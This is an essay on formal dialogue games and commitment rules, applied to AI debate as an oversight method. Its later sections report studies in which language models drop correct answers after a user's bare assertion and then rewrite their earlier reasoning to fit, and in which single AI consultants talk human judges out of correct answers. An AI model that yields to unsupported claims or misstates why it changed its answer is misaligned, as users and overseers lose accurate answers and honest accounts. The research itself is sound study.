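*Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (Mackenzie, 1979) presents a system called DC. As soon as one player states p, p enters both players' commitment stores, before the listener can object. Prakken says this rule captures the principle "silence implies consent" and describes DC's commitment rules as quite nonstandard.

If the listener asks "Why p?", p leaves the listener's store but stays in the speaker's. The challenge is added to the listener's store. This prevents circular arguments, because a player can't answer a challenge with a statement that is itself under challenge. If Olga challenges p, Paul defends it with q, and Olga then challenges q, he can't give p as his reason for q.

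Defending a statement creates a further commitment. When Paul answers "Why p?" with q, both q and "if q then p" go into the two speakers' stores, even if neither Paul nor Olga states the conditional.

Accounts of DC differ on how a listener can remove a commitment. Prakken says that only a challenge can remove it. *A method for the computational modelling of dialectical argument with dialogue games* (Bench-Capon, Geldard and Leng, 2000) also specifies a withdrawal move, which removes a statement from the store of the player who makes it.

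Under their specification, a plain denial doesn't keep a statement out of the listener's store. If Paul says that his car is safe and Olga replies that it isn't, both statements enter both stores, so each player is committed to a contradiction. Either can demand that the other resolve it by withdrawing one of the statements, but until then "the car is safe" remains in Olga's store. In Hamblin's system, the same reply would have kept it out.

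### The same four moves under two rules

Most of the persuasion systems that Prakken reviews use a simpler rule, under which a statement commits only its speaker unless the listener explicitly concedes it. A challenge changes neither player's commitments, and a player who gives a reason becomes committed to that reason.

A shortened version of a dialogue in Prakken's review shows what difference the rule makes. Paul states that his car is safe (p). Olga replies that she came by bus (r), which is irrelevant. She later asks why the car is safe, and Paul answers that it has an airbag (q).

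DC requires strict alternation, so Paul must have a turn between Olga's reply and her challenge. Suppose he uses it to withdraw a statement that neither of them has made, which DC allows and which leaves both stores unchanged. After each of the four main moves, the stores contain:

| Move | Paul, DC | Olga, DC | Paul, speaker-only rule | Olga, speaker-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul: p | p | p | p | empty |
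| 2. Olga: r | p, r | p, r | p | r |
| 3. Olga: why p? | p, r | r, "why p?" | p | r |
| 4. Paul: q | p, r, q, if q then p | r, "why p?", q, if q then p | p, q | r |

Under the speaker-only rule, Olga's store ends up containing only her own remark about the bus, no matter how many times Paul asserts p.

Under DC, Paul's first move commits Olga to p, although he has given no reason for it and she has not spoken. Her reply about the bus commits Paul to r but leaves her committed to p. Her challenge then removes p from her commitments, so the concession lasts only until she uses a turn to object.

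After Paul's answer, Olga is committed to q and to "if q then p", which together imply p. If she leaves both in place, Paul can demand that she resolve this, and she must then either affirm p or withdraw one of the two statements. Paul can therefore use a second bare assertion to bring back his first, without having offered any evidence for the airbag. Olga can prevent this by challenging q on her next turn.

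DC's rules would also have let Paul use his extra turn to ask Olga, "Why is my car safe?" The challenge would have taken p out of his store and left it in hers. She would then have had to give a reason for a claim she had never made, or withdraw it. Under the speaker-only rule, p would not have been in her store for him to ask about.

Hamblin's system would treat the first two moves much as DC does, but with a short delay. Paul's claim would enter Olga's store only after she used her next turn to talk about the bus. If she had used that turn to ask for reasons, the claim would have stayed out.

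None of these games has a judge, so Olga corresponds to the opposing debater in an AI debate. Her store affects a judge only if the judge follows a rule of default acceptance, treating what she has not challenged as settled.

### For and against binding by silence

The main advantage of binding by silence is that it saves time. Suppose Paul's case has twenty premises and Olga disputes two of them. Under the speaker-only rule, he can't treat the other eighteen as common ground until she has conceded each one. If silence binds, she only has to raise her two objections. The rule also resembles ordinary conversation, where people usually take a remark as accepted if nobody disputes it.

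A rule that silence binds the listener also makes it harder to keep demanding reasons. Prakken points out that in many systems one player can prolong the dialogue forever by meeting every answer with another "why?". He accepts that this can happen in his own framework, where a player can avoid losing by continually challenging the other's premises.

DC gives the speaker a defence against some of these demands. If Olga challenges a statement that her own commitments immediately imply, Paul can point to those commitments instead of giving a new reason. She must then accept the statement or withdraw one of those commitments. Under a speaker-only rule, her store might contain no such commitments.

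This defence depends on what counts as an immediate implication. Moore and Hobbes report that Mackenzie wanted to settle this by observing which patterns of inference people would find it "bizarre" to deny. A player committed to q, "if q then p" and "if p then s" is immediately committed to p but not to s, which takes a second step.

However, the defence doesn't guarantee that the dialogue will end. Olga can still challenge each new reason, and Bench-Capon and colleagues note that DC places no limit on how long players can keep introducing new statements. Binding by silence mostly saves players from rearguing points that one of them has already let pass.

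One objection is that silence isn't assent. Olga may have ignored Paul's claim because she thought it irrelevant, needed time to think or knew nothing about cars. DC puts p in her store whatever her reason. A defender of the rule can reply that the store records what she has to answer for, not what she believes. But someone who reads the store later can't tell whether she considered and granted a point or missed it.

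The difference matters when one side understands the subject better. Moore and Hobbes chose a slightly amended version of DC for a teaching program in which a computer would argue against a student's position on a controversial issue. The rules would add each of the computer's claims to the student's store immediately, even if the student had not understood it.

A speaker may also be able to make claims faster than a listener can challenge them, even in DC, which allows only one move per turn. Each answer to a challenge adds two statements to the listener's store, and the listener can challenge only one of them. Suppose Olga objects at every opportunity, challenging p, then Paul's reason for p, then his reason for that reason, and so on. After ten challenges and ten answers, her store contains ten "if" statements that she has never challenged, along with Paul's latest reason.

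Switching to withdrawals would not clear the list quickly either, because Olga would remove one statement per turn while Paul could add one per turn by asserting something new. Hamblin's system makes this easier for the listener, because a single "no commitment" can cover both Paul's reason and the link to his conclusion, and Olga can ask for support in the same turn.

AI debates usually let debaters make many claims in one turn. In a 750-character speech, for example, a debater could make ten claims of 75 characters each. If an adequate reply to each claim took 150 characters, an opponent with the same limit could answer only five. If unanswered claims counted as conceded, the first debater would win the other five, even if all ten were false and the opponent knew it.

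The rules could allow a blanket refusal, such as "I accept none of that." But if refusing had no drawback, a careful listener would do it every turn, which would have nearly the same effect as the speaker-only rule. A rule that binds listeners by their silence saves time only if objecting has some drawback, and that drawback can make a listener concede claims without agreeing to them.

In US civil procedure, a bare allegation can bind a defendant who fails to deny it in an answer, but it can't by itself get a case past a motion to dismiss. Under Rule 8(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant who must answer a complaint admits every allegation that the answer doesn't deny, except those about the amount of damages. A defendant who doesn't know whether an allegation is true can say so, and this has the effect of a denial, much like "no commitment" in Hamblin's system. Before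 answering, the defendant can ask the court to dismiss the case. The judge then normally assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, but in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this assumption doesn't extend to conclusory allegations, which state a conclusion without supporting facts. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, alleged that Attorney General John Ashcroft was the "principal architect" of a policy of harsh, discriminatory detention. The Court treated this allegation as conclusory and did not presume that it was true.

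### Taking a commitment back

How much a silent concession matters depends on how easily the listener can retract it. Hamblin described a version of the medieval Obligation Game in which players can't retract anything. Woods and Walton call such systems cumulative. If a cumulative system also treated silence as concession, one missed objection would commit the listener to the claim for the rest of the dialogue.

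Both DC and Hamblin's main system allow retraction. Mackenzie explains in a 2011 essay how this limits the force of logic in a dialogue. Someone who has agreed to all the premises of a valid argument may not deny its conclusion or ask for reasons to accept it, but regains the right to do both by withdrawing a premise.

People need this freedom in order to correct their mistakes. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, points out that resolving a dispute requires someone to retract either a point of view or a doubt about one. A person who never gives way, even to compelling arguments, is hardly a reasonable participant. But Krabbe warns that retractions can easily disrupt a discussion if they are too frequent or come at critical points.

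Suppose Olga spends several turns getting Paul to agree that his car is very fast and that very fast cars are unsafe. If he can drop either commitment without penalty once he sees where the argument leads, she has gained nothing. Likewise, in the earlier dispute about 1,024 numbers, Bob could find Alice's error only if she couldn't change her totals.

Free retraction can also let two claims support each other. Woods and Walton show this with a dialogue in Hamblin's system. White begins by accepting B, along with "if A then B" and "if B then A", and Black accepts all of these and A as well:

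1. White asks why A is true. Black answers with B and "if B then A".
2. White grants A, and Black moves on to another subject.
3. White has second thoughts, retracts B and asks why B is true. Black answers with A and "if A then B".
4. White grants B again.

White ends up committed to both A and B, although Black has supported each claim only with the other. Hamblin had considered two rules to block circular reasoning. One was the restriction on asking "why?" about a statement in one's own store, and the other required every reason to be something both players already accepted. The dialogue obeys both rules, because both players already accepted each claim when Black used it as a reason.

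The problem starts when White retracts B but keeps A and "if A then B", which together imply B. Hamblin's system allows this because stores don't have to be consistent. White could have avoided the circle by also withdrawing A, whose only support had been B. A stricter system could require players to give up whatever still implies the statement they are retracting, as Walton and Krabbe's persuasion dialogues do.

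A penalty can also discourage careless retraction. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, where the players' commitments alone decide the outcome, a player who retracts the main claim loses the dispute. Paul can still withdraw his statement about the airbag without losing, as long as he maintains that the car is safe.

Krabbe describes a kind of solution in which the rules for retraction vary with the type of dialogue and commitment. Such rules could treat a claim someone asserted differently from one they merely let pass. Olga might be free to withdraw any commitment she had acquired through silence, while Paul faced a penalty for withdrawing his own assertions. She would then be less likely to lose a dispute because she had failed to object, and he would still have a reason to be careful about what he claimed.

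## Forced concessions and the standing of an unsupported claim

A listener who does not challenge several small claims may later have to accept a large one that follows from them. *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, gives rules for when a speaker can insist on this. The book sorts dialogues into six types by their goal: persuasion, negotiation (settling a conflict of interest with a deal), information-seeking (learning what others know), deliberation (deciding what to do), inquiry (reaching knowledge that everyone accepts), and quarrel (a verbal substitute for a fight).

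Krabbe would let participants retract a good deal in a deliberation and much less in an inquiry. Persuasion has a permissive form and a rigorous form, which differ mainly in what a participant can retract.

### What a participant can refuse

In a permissive persuasion dialogue, the participants explore what each other thinks. Each turn must answer every claim and argument in the other side's last turn, so participants can't ignore a point or become committed to it through silence. Prakken applies these rules to the dispute over Paul's car. When Paul says that the car is safe because it has an airbag, Olga must concede or challenge two statements: that the car has an airbag, and that if it has one, it is safe. If she concedes both, she must also concede that the car is safe or take back one of her concessions.

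Walton and Krabbe separate assertions from mere concessions. A speaker has to defend an assertion on request, but someone who makes a mere concession only lets the other side use it in an argument. In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold, and Olga asks why. He asks whether she agrees that the almanac is right, and she says yes. He would be wrong to then ask why she thinks so, because she may have accepted the almanac on trust and doesn't have to give a reason.

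Some concessions are harder to withdraw than others. A participant in a permissive dialogue can drop a free concession without explaining why, but dropping a presumption requires a reason. If Bruce usually trusts the almanac but questions it in one case, Wilma can ask why, and he has to justify his doubt. An axiom is a statement both sides have agreed to keep throughout, and anyone who rejects it leaves the dialogue.

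Participants may also have convictions they have never stated and may not be aware of. Peter might tell Olga that she has always trusted the almanac completely and can't deny it. Krabbe suggests that if she admits this, she should be unable to withdraw it for the rest of the dialogue. Peter has only pointed to something Olga already believed, without offering any evidence about the almanac itself.

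Rigorous dialogues allow no retractions except those that end the dialogue. Walton and Krabbe place them inside permissive dialogues to break a deadlock. If Paul thinks Olga's position clearly implies a statement that she refuses to grant, he can demand a rigorous dialogue about that statement. If he wins, she must concede it, and she can retract it later only by also retracting one of the concessions he used to win. If he loses, the permissive dialogue continues from where it stopped.

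Suppose Olga has granted that Paul's car has an airbag, that every car with an airbag has passed a crash test, and that every car that has passed a crash test is safe. She still refuses to say that Paul's car is safe. She could withdraw any of the three statements in a permissive dialogue, but not in a rigorous one. In a rigorous dialogue, Paul can therefore get her to concede first that his car has passed a crash test and then that it is safe.

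Paul wins because Olga conceded three earlier statements. Repeating "my car is safe" would not have helped him, and she could have stopped him by challenging any of the three statements when he first made it. But if he gave no support for them and she granted them without thinking, he has still forced the conclusion in small steps by bare assertion.

### A chain of three concessions

Real conversations rarely rely on rules as strict as "every car with an airbag". Caminada, in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, models conversations in which one person confronts another with the usual consequences of a claim, as Socrates did and as lawyers do in cross-examination. His example begins with someone who claims that there will be a lasting tax cut next year. A critic replies with three questions:

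1. Wouldn't a tax cut produce a budget deficit in the current economy? The speaker concedes that it would.
2. Wouldn't a deficit lead to a fine from Brussels? The speaker concedes this too.
3. Wouldn't the fine leave no room for a lasting tax cut? The speaker agrees, and has now contradicted the original claim.

Caminada describes the critic as committed only to the claim that the speaker's own position leads to each consequence. The critic has not taken a position on tax cuts.

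The critic also gives no support for the links between the steps. In Mackenzie's system DC, the critic would have to assert "if there is a deficit, there will be a fine" and defend it if challenged. Caminada instead puts the burden on the speaker, who becomes committed to the consequence unless there is a reason to think the link fails. He justifies this by appealing to principles both people already accept as members of a group. Two lawyers, for example, are bound by the general principles of their jurisdiction.

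In another version of the dialogue, the speaker escapes at the second step by arguing that France and Germany have deficits too and that the European Union is unlikely to enforce a rule against its most powerful members. The critic accepts this and concedes that the tax cut will probably happen.

The two versions start from the same claim and reach opposite results, depending on whether the speaker thinks of France and Germany. If Brussels would not impose a fine, a false link leads the speaker in the first version to give up a claim that may be true. The contradiction shows that at least one of the speaker's statements is false, but not which.

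A chain of links that each hold only "normally" is also less reliable than any single link. If each of the three steps has an 80% chance of holding once the previous one has, all three hold only about 51% of the time. Someone who finds each question reasonable can therefore end up conceding a claim on little better than even odds. A debate judge who lacks the relevant knowledge can see the contradiction at the end but may have no way to assess the links.

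### When a claim is in and when it is out

Many persuasion dialogues end only when one side concedes or retracts the main claim, so a stubborn player can avoid losing by never giving in. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) therefore defines who is winning at every stage. Each reply either attacks an earlier move by the other side or surrenders to it. A player attacks a claim by asking "why?" and attacks a "why?" by giving an argument. A player surrenders to a claim by conceding it, and to a "why?" by retracting the claim it challenged.

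A move is *in* if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attacking reply to it is *out*. Otherwise it is *out*. A move with no replies is therefore *in*. The person who made the opening claim is winning whenever that claim is *in*.

The full dispute about the car goes as follows:

| Move | Role | Paul's opening claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul claims that his car is safe | opens the dispute | in |
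| 2. Olga asks why it is safe | attacks 1 | out |
| 3. Paul argues that it is safe since it has an airbag | attacks 2 | in |
| 4. Olga concedes that it has an airbag | concedes a premise of 3 | in |
| 5. Olga argues that it isn't safe, since newspapers report airbags expanding without cause | attacks 3 | out |
| 6. Paul concedes that newspapers report this | concedes a premise of 5 | out |
| 7. Paul argues that newspapers are unreliable about technology | attacks 5 | in |
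| 8. Olga argues that the car isn't safe, since its top speed is very high | attacks 3 | out |
| 9. Paul retracts his claim | surrenders to 2 | out |

At move 5, Olga's argument is *in* because nobody has answered it. Paul's argument about the airbag is then *out*, so her original "why?" is *in* again and his claim is *out*. Move 7 reverses all of this. Move 8 reverses it again, because one successful attack is enough to defeat Paul's argument, even though he has dealt with the newspaper reports.

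Paul is winning after move 1, when he merely asserts that his car is safe, but only until Olga asks for a reason. She can ask without knowing anything about cars or claiming that his is unsafe. After that, repeating the claim can't help him, and he needs an argument to restore it.

The argument can itself be a bare assertion. Paul supports his claim by saying that the car has an airbag, which nobody has shown. Olga concedes the airbag, but if she had asked "Why should I believe that?", his claim would have been *out* again. Prakken calls this a shifting "burden to attack", meaning that whoever is currently losing has to attack something or remain the loser.

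Answering a bare assertion with an argument can be a mistake. In a ten-move example in Prakken's article, the proponent argues for p and supports both of his premises. The opponent objects, "Not p, since u." The proponent replies, "Not u, since v," and the opponent asks, "Why v?" The proponent has no answer at that point, so his reply is *out*, the objection is *in* and p is *out*.

The opponent has given no support for u. If the proponent had asked "Why u?", the objection would have been *out* and he would have been winning. By arguing against u, he gave himself something to defend instead of making the opponent support u. The rules still let him ask the question later.

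These labels don't measure belief, or even agreement. After move 1, Paul's claim is *in*, but Olga has no commitments. A claim can also be *in* because neither player notices an objection. Prakken describes cases where premises from different parts of a dialogue combine into an argument against the main claim, but nobody makes that argument. He can prove that the winner matches what follows from the undefeated information only by assuming that the players make every relevant logical move.

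### Endless "why?" and the burden of proof

A player who can defeat any bare assertion by asking "why?" can also misuse the question. Suppose Olga responds to each of Paul's reasons by asking for another. His claim is *in* after each reason and *out* after each question. If the dispute stops after ten moves, Paul has made a claim and given four reasons, while Olga has asked five questions and wins without having said anything about the car. If it stops after eleven, Paul has given one more reason and wins.

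Banning irrelevant moves would not help either. Prakken does this in one protocol, where a move is relevant only if defeating its target would make the speaker the current winner. Under that rule, a "why?" aimed at Paul's latest reason is always relevant.

One remedy is to agree in advance on facts that nobody may dispute. Prakken calls these facts the context of a dialogue. The context could be the relevant laws in a legal dispute, or a description of a machine in an argument about why it broke down. If Paul's reasons reach a fact in the context, Olga has to stop asking for further reasons. Verified quotations could have a similar role in an AI debate, although Olga could still ask why a quotation supports the conclusion.

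A third party can also reverse the burden of proof by requiring Olga, once she challenges a statement, to argue that it is false. This ends the chain of questions but greatly strengthens a bare assertion. If Olga has to show that the car has no airbag, Paul's statement stands until she finds evidence, even though he could easily have opened the door to show her the airbag. Reversing the burden makes more sense when the speaker has already given substantial support or when the challenger has better access to the evidence.

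Krabbe's presumptions have the same effect in a narrower set of cases. Bruce has to explain why he doubts the almanac because he usually trusts it, but he can still ask for support for an unfamiliar claim. If a debate judge presumes that a debater's factual statements are true, the opponent must disprove every false one, whereas a judge who presumes nothing lets the opponent demand support for every statement, including the true ones.

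### When an agent has to accept a claim

Prakken's labels don't refer to what the players believe. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud took a different approach in 2003 by giving software agents rules for deciding what to assert and accept. As Prakken explains, each agent has an attitude towards making claims and another towards accepting them:

| What the agent needs | Attitude when asserting | Attitude when accepting |
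|---|---|---|
| An argument for the claim | confident | credulous |
| An argument for the claim, and no stronger argument against it | careful | cautious |
| An acceptable argument for the claim | thoughtful | sceptical |

An argument is acceptable here if it belongs to the grounded extension, the set of arguments that Dung's cautious reasoner would accept. In one protocol, an agent that hears a claim must concede it if the agent's attitude allows. Otherwise, the agent must assert the opposite if allowed, or ask for reasons if not. It then applies the same rules to each premise of the reply.

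Prakken gives a case where these rules don't protect a sceptical agent from bare assertion, though they seem to. One agent believes p and claims it. The other has no beliefs and must concede p immediately, whatever its attitude.

This happens because each agent reasons from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitments. Once the first agent has claimed p, p is among its commitments, so the second agent can use p as an argument for p. The second agent has no beliefs that would support an argument against p, so even if it is sceptical, it has to accept p just because the first agent claimed it.

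The rule that causes the problem is optional. If the second agent reasoned only from its own beliefs, it would have no argument for p and would ask for one. The first agent could only repeat p, and a ban on repetition would end the dialogue without agreement.

A debate judge who has not read the story is much like the agent with no beliefs. If the judge treats each debater's statements as information to reason from, an unsupported statement can end up counting as evidence for itself. The judge needs to distinguish "the debater said p" from "p", as Elasky and colleagues do when they contrast testimony with a claim to verify.

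Agents with beliefs of their own can have the opposite problem. In another of Prakken's examples, the first agent believes q and "if q then p", and the second believes that p is false. Both agents rank the first agent's beliefs above the second's. The first agent claims p. If other agents' commitments count as the weakest evidence, a cautious or sceptical listener must reply that p is false. When the first agent asks why, the listener gives that same claim as the reason. The dialogue then ends before the first agent can mention q, which would have supported the better conclusion.

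An agent's attitude when asserting can also determine whose reasons get discussed. Prakken runs the car dispute under these rules and assumes that Paul and Olga find all their information equally good. If Olga is confident, she must immediately claim that the car isn't safe, and the rest of the dialogue is about her reasons. If she is thoughtful, she isn't allowed to make that claim, so she asks Paul for his reasons instead. Both dialogues end without agreement.

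The formal results on outcomes differ by protocol. In a related paper from 2003, Parsons and McBurney prove for one protocol that if both agents end up committed to a claim, the claim follows defeasibly from their combined beliefs, meaning that further information could overturn the inference. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud prove that this doesn't always hold for another protocol.

The favourable result guarantees only that the agents' combined beliefs support the conclusion, not that the conclusion is true. When the first agent believes p and the second believes nothing, their combined beliefs contain only p, so p follows from them. The forced concession therefore satisfies the standard even if p is false.

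An agent may also concede a claim when it could defend the opposite equally well. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) gives an example in which a proponent and an opponent argue over whether Victor is a researcher. The proponent says that Victor teaches a graduate course, so he is a professor and therefore a researcher. The opponent objects that Victor is a teaching assistant on an undergraduate course, and teaching assistants can't be researchers. The proponent replies that Victor also teaches the same undergraduate course, which makes him a lecturer, and lecturers can't be teaching assistants. The opponent has no answer and concedes.

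The information about Victor is inconsistent, however, and the opponent could have defended the claim that he is a teaching assistant in the same way. Ho and Schlobach conclude only that Victor is possibly a researcher, so a judge who read the concession as proof would be too confident.

### Disputes that a third party decides

In pure persuasion, the participants decide their own dispute. In what Prakken calls conflict resolution, a participant can lose without conceding, as when a court convicts a defendant who maintains his innocence throughout the trial. AI debate is conflict resolution, because the judge can reject an answer that its debater still defends.

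Thomas Gordon's 1994 Pleadings Game models the stage before a civil trial, when the parties identify what the court has to decide. Each player must respond to every relevant point the other side has raised. A claim that one party concedes joins a shared body of accepted information. A player can also challenge a challenge, which leaves the claim for trial.

If the parties still disagree about something at the end, there is no winner and the case goes to court. If they agree on everything, the plaintiff wins if the main claim follows from the accepted information, and the defendant wins otherwise. A false claim that the defendant concedes therefore never reaches the court as an issue. But the defendant can refuse to concede an unsupported claim, which keeps it from becoming settled.

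A third party doesn't always have real power. Bench-Capon and colleagues' Toulmin Diagram Game has a referee who assigns turns and ends the dialogue once the players have conceded or retracted every claim. Prakken points out that the referee has only one legal move at any point, so the rules could replace the referee.

In *A formal model of adjudication dialogues* (2008), Prakken gave the third party a larger role. The two sides first argue their case before a neutral adjudicator, who mostly mediates but can rule on which evidence is admissible and who has the burden of proof. The adjudicator then decides the dispute in a separate phase, using the claims, arguments and evidence from the first phase.

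This is closer to AI debate than a game between Paul and Olga is, but many debate judges take part only in the decision phase. By then, a judge who finds an unsupported claim cannot ask for a reason and can only guess whether the debater had one. An adjudicator who could intervene while both sides still had turns might tell the debater to support the claim, or the opponent to say what is wrong with it.

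### Contradictions, retreats and consistent lies

A judge who can see what each debater has committed to can catch contradictions that develop over several turns. Prakken gives an example from cross-examination. A witness says that a suspect was at home with her on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student, then whether the day was during the summer holiday, and she says yes to both. He then asks her to agree that all students are away during the summer holiday.

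The early questions don't reveal where the prosecutor is heading, so the witness can't easily adjust her answers. But she has contradicted herself only if she accepts that all students are away. If she says she stayed at home that summer, her story is consistent again, whether or not it is true.

A record also shows when a debater has quietly weakened a claim. A debater might first say that every car with an airbag is safe, then later defend only the claim that most are. A judge might not notice the change without a record. The opponent can use the record to ask the debater to defend the original statement or openly withdraw it.

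But checking a record of commitments for contradictions can't reveal a falsehood that the speaker maintains consistently. If Paul's car has no airbag, he can still say that it does, repeat this whenever anyone asks, and avoid saying anything that conflicts with it. The entries in his commitment store will then be consistent, which shows only that they could all be true together.

Olga can ask for details she could check, such as the car's make and year. But Paul can decline to give any, and his refusal won't count against him in a system that only checks for contradictions.

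Resolving a contradiction can make a record less accurate. Suppose a debater is committed to two conflicting statements, one true and one false. The rules of these dialogue games require the debater to give up one of them, but not necessarily the false one. If the true statement is harder to defend against this opponent, the debater may drop it, leaving a record that is consistent but contains a false statement.

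### Language models that keep a record

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents PERSUASIO, a platform that tracks commitments in debates between people and language models. Under its rules, which come from Prakken's 2006 review, participants can claim, ask why, ask for an opinion, give reasons, concede and retract. A language model sorts each sentence into one of these moves, updates the speaker's commitments and checks whether a new statement means the same as an earlier one.

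The study included 192 debates: 144 between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. All were about the trade-offs of British government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The human debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, all from 2025 or earlier. Each had a basic version, a second in which several model calls proposed and selected sentences, and a third that could also retrieve political arguments from a database.

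A debate ended when someone conceded the opponent's opening claim or retracted their own. It was a draw if neither had happened after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person was taking part. Robinson and colleagues used the results to rank all 22 debaters by what they call logical persuasiveness. For a second ranking, 3,234 people compared short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgements.

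Readers ranked the nine model versions in the top nine places. The ranking by debate results was more mixed, with a person first and people in five of the top ten places (the paper's text gives six, but its published ranking shows five). Readers ranked GPT-4o with retrieval first, but it came thirteenth in debate results. They ranked one student last who came tenth in debate results. The two rankings ordered roughly 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters differently.

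Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well. The results support the weaker claim that readers' preferences don't predict which model gets its opponent to concede. Each model judged whether it had conceded or retracted its own opening claim, so a model could do badly by giving in too easily or well by never giving in. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this and say a neutral judge might have produced different results. They also describe the study as exploratory and report no significance tests.

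PERSUASIO records debaters' commitments but doesn't use Prakken's *in* and *out* labels to choose a winner, and a debater doesn't lose just for failing to support a claim. If Olga asked why Paul's car was safe and he never answered, his claim would be *out* under Prakken's rules, but on PERSUASIO he would at worst draw unless he retracted his claim or conceded hers.

The instructions may also have discouraged both reasons and concessions. In the more complex versions, the prompt for selecting sentences ranked types of move by persuasiveness, with claims at the top, above reasons given in answer to a challenge, and concessions and retractions at the bottom. The platform counts an unrequested reason as a claim, so the ranking did not favor only bare assertions. But a model that followed it would make a new claim before answering a challenge to an old one.

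The record itself contained errors. Robinson and colleagues had the three models sort 60 sentences into the six types of move, and the models' macro-F1 scores were around 0.60 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 averages accuracy across the types and penalises both missed and false labels. Much of the difficulty came from telling a challenge from an ordinary question, which a system must do reliably to tell whether a debater has answered a challenge. When the researchers left out the "why?" category, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78.

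Robinson and colleagues describe *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) as the closest earlier work. It also has people debate language models under a formal dialogue model, and it examines whether the language models can sustain a debate over many turns and how that ability relates to their understanding of the debate's structure.

Robinson and colleagues don't measure how often models keep to their commitments or concede when they should. To measure this, a researcher could find points in a debate where a model is committed to both "p" and "if p then q", have the opponent ask it to accept "q", and count how often it concedes, openly withdraws a premise or changes the subject. The 192 published transcripts could provide a first estimate, but someone would need to check the recorded commitments by hand.

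## How human and model judges respond to assertion

A record of commitments shows what debaters have granted each other, but the judge in an AI debate is usually still free to believe a claim that nobody has supported or conceded. Several experiments measure how judges use that freedom with untrained debaters, who are told to argue for a side but have had no practice at persuading a particular judge. Most of these experiments measure persuasion in general, because the speakers mix assertions with reasons and evidence. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) comes closer to testing bare assertion because it varies how much reasoning accompanies a claim, but it doesn't study two-sided debate.

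### When a user contradicts a model

Kim and Khashabi put multiple-choice questions to eight language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. The questions covered common sense, logic, medicine and a range of academic subjects. Each model wrote out its reasoning and chose an answer. The researchers then took a different answer from another model and presented it to the first model as a follow-up message from a user. The first model had been right in about half the cases, and the user's answer was right in the rest.

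Some messages were formally worded instructions to assess what followed, consider the model's own earlier analysis and choose a final answer. Each included the other model's full reasoning, about half of it, or only its answer. Other messages were casual remarks, such as "The answer should be C." In a separate test, the model judged which of the two answers was correct when both were shown side by side with their reasoning.

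The table gives averages across the eight models. The last column assumes equal numbers of true and false rebuttals.

| Rebuttal | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | False share of accepted rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 34% |
| Formal, half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 40% |
| Formal, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 41% |
| Casual, names the point of disagreement | 38.1% | 58.8% | 39% |
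| Casual, "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 40% |
| Casual, "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 45% |
| Side by side, both with full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% | 36% |

Formal rebuttals were more effective when they included reasons. Those that gave only an answer overturned 16.4% of the models' correct answers, while those with full reasoning overturned 45.2%. All eight models followed this pattern. The quality of the reasoning mattered too. Kim and Khashabi had another model score each argument in 319 pairs, with a maximum of 25 points. On average, successful rebuttals scored 0.89 points higher than the original argument, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.58 points lower.

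The message "The answer should be C", which gives no reason, overturned 75.7% of correct answers. The figure ranged from 46.6% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Llama 3.3. Kim and Khashabi conclude that casual assertiveness can sometimes outweigh detailed reasoning. But their comparison doesn't isolate tone, because only the formal messages included an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis. The formal answer-only message also included an instruction to assess "the following reasoning" but gave none, which may have drawn attention to its absence.

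Comparing two of the casual remarks avoids both problems. "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" and "The answer should be C" make the same claim, and neither gives a reason or mentions the earlier analysis. The second, more confident wording overturned 33 percentage points more of the correct answers. Giving in may have been partly reasonable, since a user who says what the answer should be sounds like someone with an answer key. That reason is weaker for a debate judge, who knows that both debaters will claim to be right.

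The models' agreement with the confident remark was weak evidence that it was true. If users made 100 true corrections and 100 false ones with that remark, the models would accept about 93 of the true ones and 76 of the false ones. With the formal answer-only message, they would accept about 32 of the true ones and 16 of the false ones.

The conversations also differ from debate because the model is defending its own answer, and nobody replies to the user on its behalf. The side-by-side test is closer to a debate judge's task. The models abandoned fewer correct answers in that test than when a user sent them the same full reasoning (31% against 45%), although GPT-4o mini abandoned more. But both answers in the side-by-side test came with reasons. A direct test of a debate judge would give reasons for only one side.

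Kim and Khashabi also noticed that when the models changed their answers, they seldom apologised and instead distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. Someone who read only the final explanation could therefore think a model had changed its mind on the merits when it had conceded to a bare assertion.

### One speaker or two

People also give up correct answers when a single speaker argues against them. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could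 question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned side. The speakers had scientific sources to cite, so the study tests persuasion with evidence rather than bare assertion.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The small drop in consultancy combines large shifts in both directions. In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of judges still had the right answer at the end. In the 83 sessions where the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 74.7% of judges changed to the right answer.

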